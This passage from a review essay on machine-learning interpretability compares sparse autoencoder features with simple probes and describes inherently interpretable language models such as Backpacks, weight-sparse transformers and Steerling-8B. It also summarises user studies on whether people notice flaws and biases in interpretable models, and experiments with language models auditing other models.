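An earlier study reported a small advantage for features, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its baseline was too weak. When they let the feature probes use a whole text instead of only its last token, the share of tasks on which those probes beat ordinary ones rose to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text in a sensible way.

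Features did expose one spurious pattern that nobody had planted. In a dataset meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT's, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million word fragments of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe could therefore have led them to the same discovery, but it gives only one overall pattern, and a dictionary can separate several.

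*Position* (2025) replies that the negative results concern concepts researchers already know, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment with professors and nurses, because a probe for gender needs gender labels, which Marks and colleagues didn't use to choose their features. The full-stop example weakens the reply, because the simple probe also revealed a cue nobody had been looking for.

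Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new type of autoencoder that beats older ones on the *SAEBench* tests but is only marginally better on the 113 tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its title that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) implies that ordinary neurons may be less tangled than most of this research assumes.

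### Sense vectors in Backpack models

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network it describes. Rudin proposes building an interpretable model from the start instead, and several groups have tried this with language models.

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word 16 vectors, which they call sense vectors. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum:

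output = sum, over every word so far and each of its senses, of weight × sense vector

An ordinary transformer reads the whole text and sets the weights, which can't be negative. The sense vectors don't change with the context, so a reader can list the words that a sense makes more likely, and that list holds in every sentence. For example, one sense of "science" makes "fiction" and "denial" more likely, while another does the same for "experiments" and "rats". The bag-of-words version of word2vec is a simple case of this design, with one sense for each word and equal weights.

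Hewitt and colleagues looked through these lists and noticed that sense 10 of many profession words made the stereotypical pronoun more likely. Suppose that in "My nurse said that", sense 10 adds 1 to the score of "she" relative to "he", and everything else adds 0.5. Then "she" is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as "he". Halving sense 10 lowers the ratio to e^1 ≈ 2.7, and removing it lowers the ratio to e^0.5 ≈ 1.6.

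They tested this on short prompts that each contained one profession word. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun by the probability of the other, so an unbiased model would average 1.

| Model | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 7.02 |
| Ordinary transformer, gender direction removed from the profession word | 6.72 |
| Backpack | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
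| Backpack, sense 10 reduced by the best amount for each word | 2.16 |

Removing the gender direction, as in hard debiasing, barely helped the transformer, whose later layers transform the word's vector in complicated ways that depend on context. The edit to the Backpack worked better because nothing transforms a sense vector before the model adds it to the sum. A clear preference still remained, so sense 10 didn't hold all the gender information. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) reports the same difficulty. Turning down one sense greatly reduced the bias of the word for "police", but the same edit didn't work for other words.

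A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as a transformer with 124 million, but it scored 76.3 on a grammar test where the transformer scored 81.9. Hewitt and colleagues didn't know whether the design would work at larger sizes, and they say that no model design, including theirs, is inherently interpretable. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) allows negative weights, so that the context can suppress a sense. Its models have up to 350 million parameters and give separate senses to meanings of "rock" that the original design mixes together. It also measures how much each gender edit disturbs the model's other predictions, which the average ratio doesn't show.

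### Networks with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections between neurons, which made the rest readable. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

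The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The researchers tested each of their circuits by switching off everything outside it, which left performance intact, and then by switching off only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

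Another circuit uses a shortcut to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the opening brackets over the text instead of counting how many are still open. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 word fragments but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket over 10. The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This supports the transparency argument unusually directly, because reading the model exposed a fault that the researchers had not planted and let them predict when it would occur.

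However, explaining each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They suggest explaining an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, and they have early results for two simple coding tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can make sense of many of the remaining weights one at a time, far more often than in ordinary models. Gender stereotypes would be a harder test than brackets, since they depend on many words and have no exact rule.

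### An interpretable model with 8 billion parameters

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger interpretable model. *Steerling-8B* (2026) states that users can trace any output to the text before it, to concepts that people understand, and to the training data. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model, so in principle a user could suppress a gender concept.

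*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's paper, reports that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The tradeoff for readability was therefore far smaller than for weight-sparse transformers. However, weight-sparse training simplifies the whole calculation, while Steerling-8B presents named concepts to read.

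A LessWrong forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. This is one reader's comment, but leakage in concept bottleneck models shows that the worry is realistic. A test like the one with professors and nurses would help answer it. If suppressing the gender concept left the model's answers tied to gender, some gender information would have to be reaching them by another route.

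## Experiments on whether people notice a flaw they can see

Even if the named concepts in Steerling-8B do drive its answers, someone still has to notice the ones that shouldn't. Rudin predicted that people would notice a flaw in an interpretable model. The husky experiment and the planted-cue test can't confirm or refute this prediction, because their participants saw post hoc explanations of opaque classifiers. A better test is to show people an interpretable model with a visible flaw and record what they do.

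### A price model that overvalued bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 lay participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some participants had a model that used all eight facts, and others had one that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some could see the model's weights and others could not. The researchers made the models give the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

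In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and then priced 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of its $1.5 million prediction. Anyone who could see the model's weights could work this out. The researchers measured how well participants caught the mistake by how far their estimates differed from the model's.

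People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw all eight weights were worst. The two groups' average errors differed by $129,000. But seeing the two weights did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. They said they were slightly more confident in the model, but this difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

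Seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms. Those who saw the two-input model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's estimate. The later experiments tested why this happened.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible weights on the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Smaller corrections |
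| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing; a warning for some participants | Smaller corrections, but only without the warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload was part of the cause. The weights put more numbers on the screen, which may have distracted people from the odd layout. Guessing the model's prediction could also have influenced the first two experiments, because people who saw the weights guessed a high price and then had that guess in front of them when they estimated the price themselves. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and the effect remained. Some participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led to larger corrections, and among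 people who got it, those who saw the weights did about as well as those who didn't.

This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it, since the researchers did not measure attention. Eight visible weights should cause more overload than two, yet the number of inputs had no strong effect on how well people caught the mistake. People may instead have accepted a price because they could follow the arithmetic. The warning also meant that people didn't have to notice the problem themselves.

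The researchers could easily see from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to construct apartments on which it would fail. Seeing the same weight did not help participants who were using the model to set a price, though nobody asked them whether $350,000 per bathroom was reasonable.

### Data scientists and planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about what commonly goes wrong in their work, then built similar problems into a test with US census data from 1994. Eleven data scientists examined a model that used these data to predict who earned more than $50,000.

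Six of them had an additive model, the readable type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The other five had an opaque boosted-tree model, explained by SHAP, a popular post hoc method. SHAP splits a prediction into a base value plus a contribution from each input, using a game theory rule for sharing credit. For example, if the base value is 24% and the prediction is 60%, SHAP might attribute 20 percentage points to education and 16 to age.

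| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners given the age 38, the overall average | 4 |
| Federal employees listed under three names | 1 |
| Education entered twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit current incomes | 10 |
| 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants were asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now, which almost revealed the problem with old data. To find any of the first four problems, they had to become suspicious of a chart. At most four people did, even though the questions pointed to the right input and any sign of confusion or wish for more tests earned credit.

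The false ages produced a sharp peak at 38. One user of the additive model saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Caruana and colleagues did find a similar fault in the pneumonia data, where zeros stood for missing heart rates. Kaur's participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular, and one said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

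Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Users of the additive model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. For about half of the respondents, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, and among them, users of the additive model were more sceptical than SHAP users. This is some evidence for readable models, but the two tools explained different models, and one of the researchers, Caruana, helped develop the additive method.

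But few respondents voiced a specific suspicion. About two thirds considered the model ready for use, and rearranging the labels didn't significantly change these ratings. One respondent found it reasonable that the model predicted higher incomes for widowed people, since they were more likely to inherit. Selbst and Barocas worried that people can't judge a rule that defies intuition. The survey suggests another problem, that people can invent an intuitive reason for almost any rule. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts.

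### Accurate information that hides a bias

An explanation can mislead people even if everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

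Eighty-three lay participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw only basic information about the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw the model's accuracy statistics. The last group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the exam results of similar candidates. These extra details suggested that the model used grades, but it did not.

People shown the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Of the 28 people shown the simplest display, 12 noted a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in any other group. Nobody worked out the whole rule.

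This is weak evidence against interpretable models, because the displays never showed the rule, which fits on one line. But it does show that a developer can make a biased model look fair without lying. A dashboard for a readable model could have the same effect if it surrounds the important weight with irrelevant charts.

### Displays that helped people see bias

Clearer displays can also make people more suspicious. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, explanations of an opaque loan model's decisions. The main model used sex as an input and, in a later test, approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. The applicants included a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan.

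Adding explicit numbers to one type of chart raised people's comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and their perception of bias by 0.22. One group judged the biased model, and another judged a version trained to treat men and women more equally. People perceived less bias in the fairer model and trusted it more, so they were responding at least partly to the model itself. But adding more charts to a display of the biased model lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations. People also trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan.

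The bias was easy to suspect, because the charts listed sex as an input and the survey asked directly about discriminating factors. Some participants considered the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex and age. A proxy such as the verb "executed" in Amazon's résumé tool would probably attract much less attention.

Two smaller studies also had encouraging results. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a small human study in which some ways of highlighting influential words were useful for detecting bias in hate-speech classifiers. In a pilot for *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (2025), non-experts spotted possible disparities between groups in plotted data, a task closer to auditing outcomes than to reading a model.

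Another approach is to tell users about a bias so they don't have to find it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions. The researchers adapted the COMPAS data so that each criminal history appeared equally often for both sexes and for Black and white candidates. Participants decided more fairly when they had AI recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, and adding the chart improved fairness only marginally. They generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment shows how people respond to a warning, not whether they can detect a bias.

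### Specialists and AI systems as readers

A short online task is reasonable evidence about someone who meets a model briefly, such as a customer or a busy clerk, but weak evidence about a specialist who reviews a model for weeks and can ask where the data came from. The data scientists in Kaur's study are closer to real reviewers, but most of them hardly knew the census data, and the survey took only about 44 minutes. The doctors who read the pneumonia model could recognise a dangerous pattern because they knew the disease, whereas a data scientist might read the model's curve correctly and see nothing wrong with it.

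Studies with specialists often measure whether they like an explanation. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians reviewed three patient cases and rated SHAP's summary chart 4.5 out of 5. This rating doesn't show that they would catch a faulty model, since Kaur's participants were also confident about charts whose problems they missed.

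*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts also often have to inspect a medical model's unusual behaviour before anyone can call it spurious, because the behaviour can be clinically valid but rare. The instructions people receive probably matter as well. Wang and colleagues told data scientists editing a loan model to look for "surprising" patterns, but the people pricing apartments received no such instruction.

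Language models could read some of these charts, especially when a model has too many for one person. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) gave GPT-4 the curves of additive models one at a time, so that it could work through models with hundreds of inputs. The paper also asked GPT-4 to find surprising patterns in the pneumonia model, for example in the curve for creatinine. It reports that everything GPT-4 said in describing a model was correct, but an accurate description can still leave out a flaw. It is also hard to learn much from the pneumonia model, because GPT-4 may have seen published discussions of it during training.

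*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test of whether a language model can find flaws planted in models that predict patients' outcomes. In 96 runs the language model could only send queries, and in six it could also see inside the model it was auditing. The prompt asked for problems and unexpected relationships but did not mention planted flaws.

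The language model also had to write a formula approximating the model under review. The formula could include terms such as 0.1 × max(age − 65, 0), which adds nothing up to age 65 and 1 at age 75. The language model had to report each problem in a form the researchers could check, such as an input whose effect contradicts medical knowledge, or the exact value at which risk jumps and the size of the jump. A vague suspicion, which earned credit in Kaur's study, would not count.
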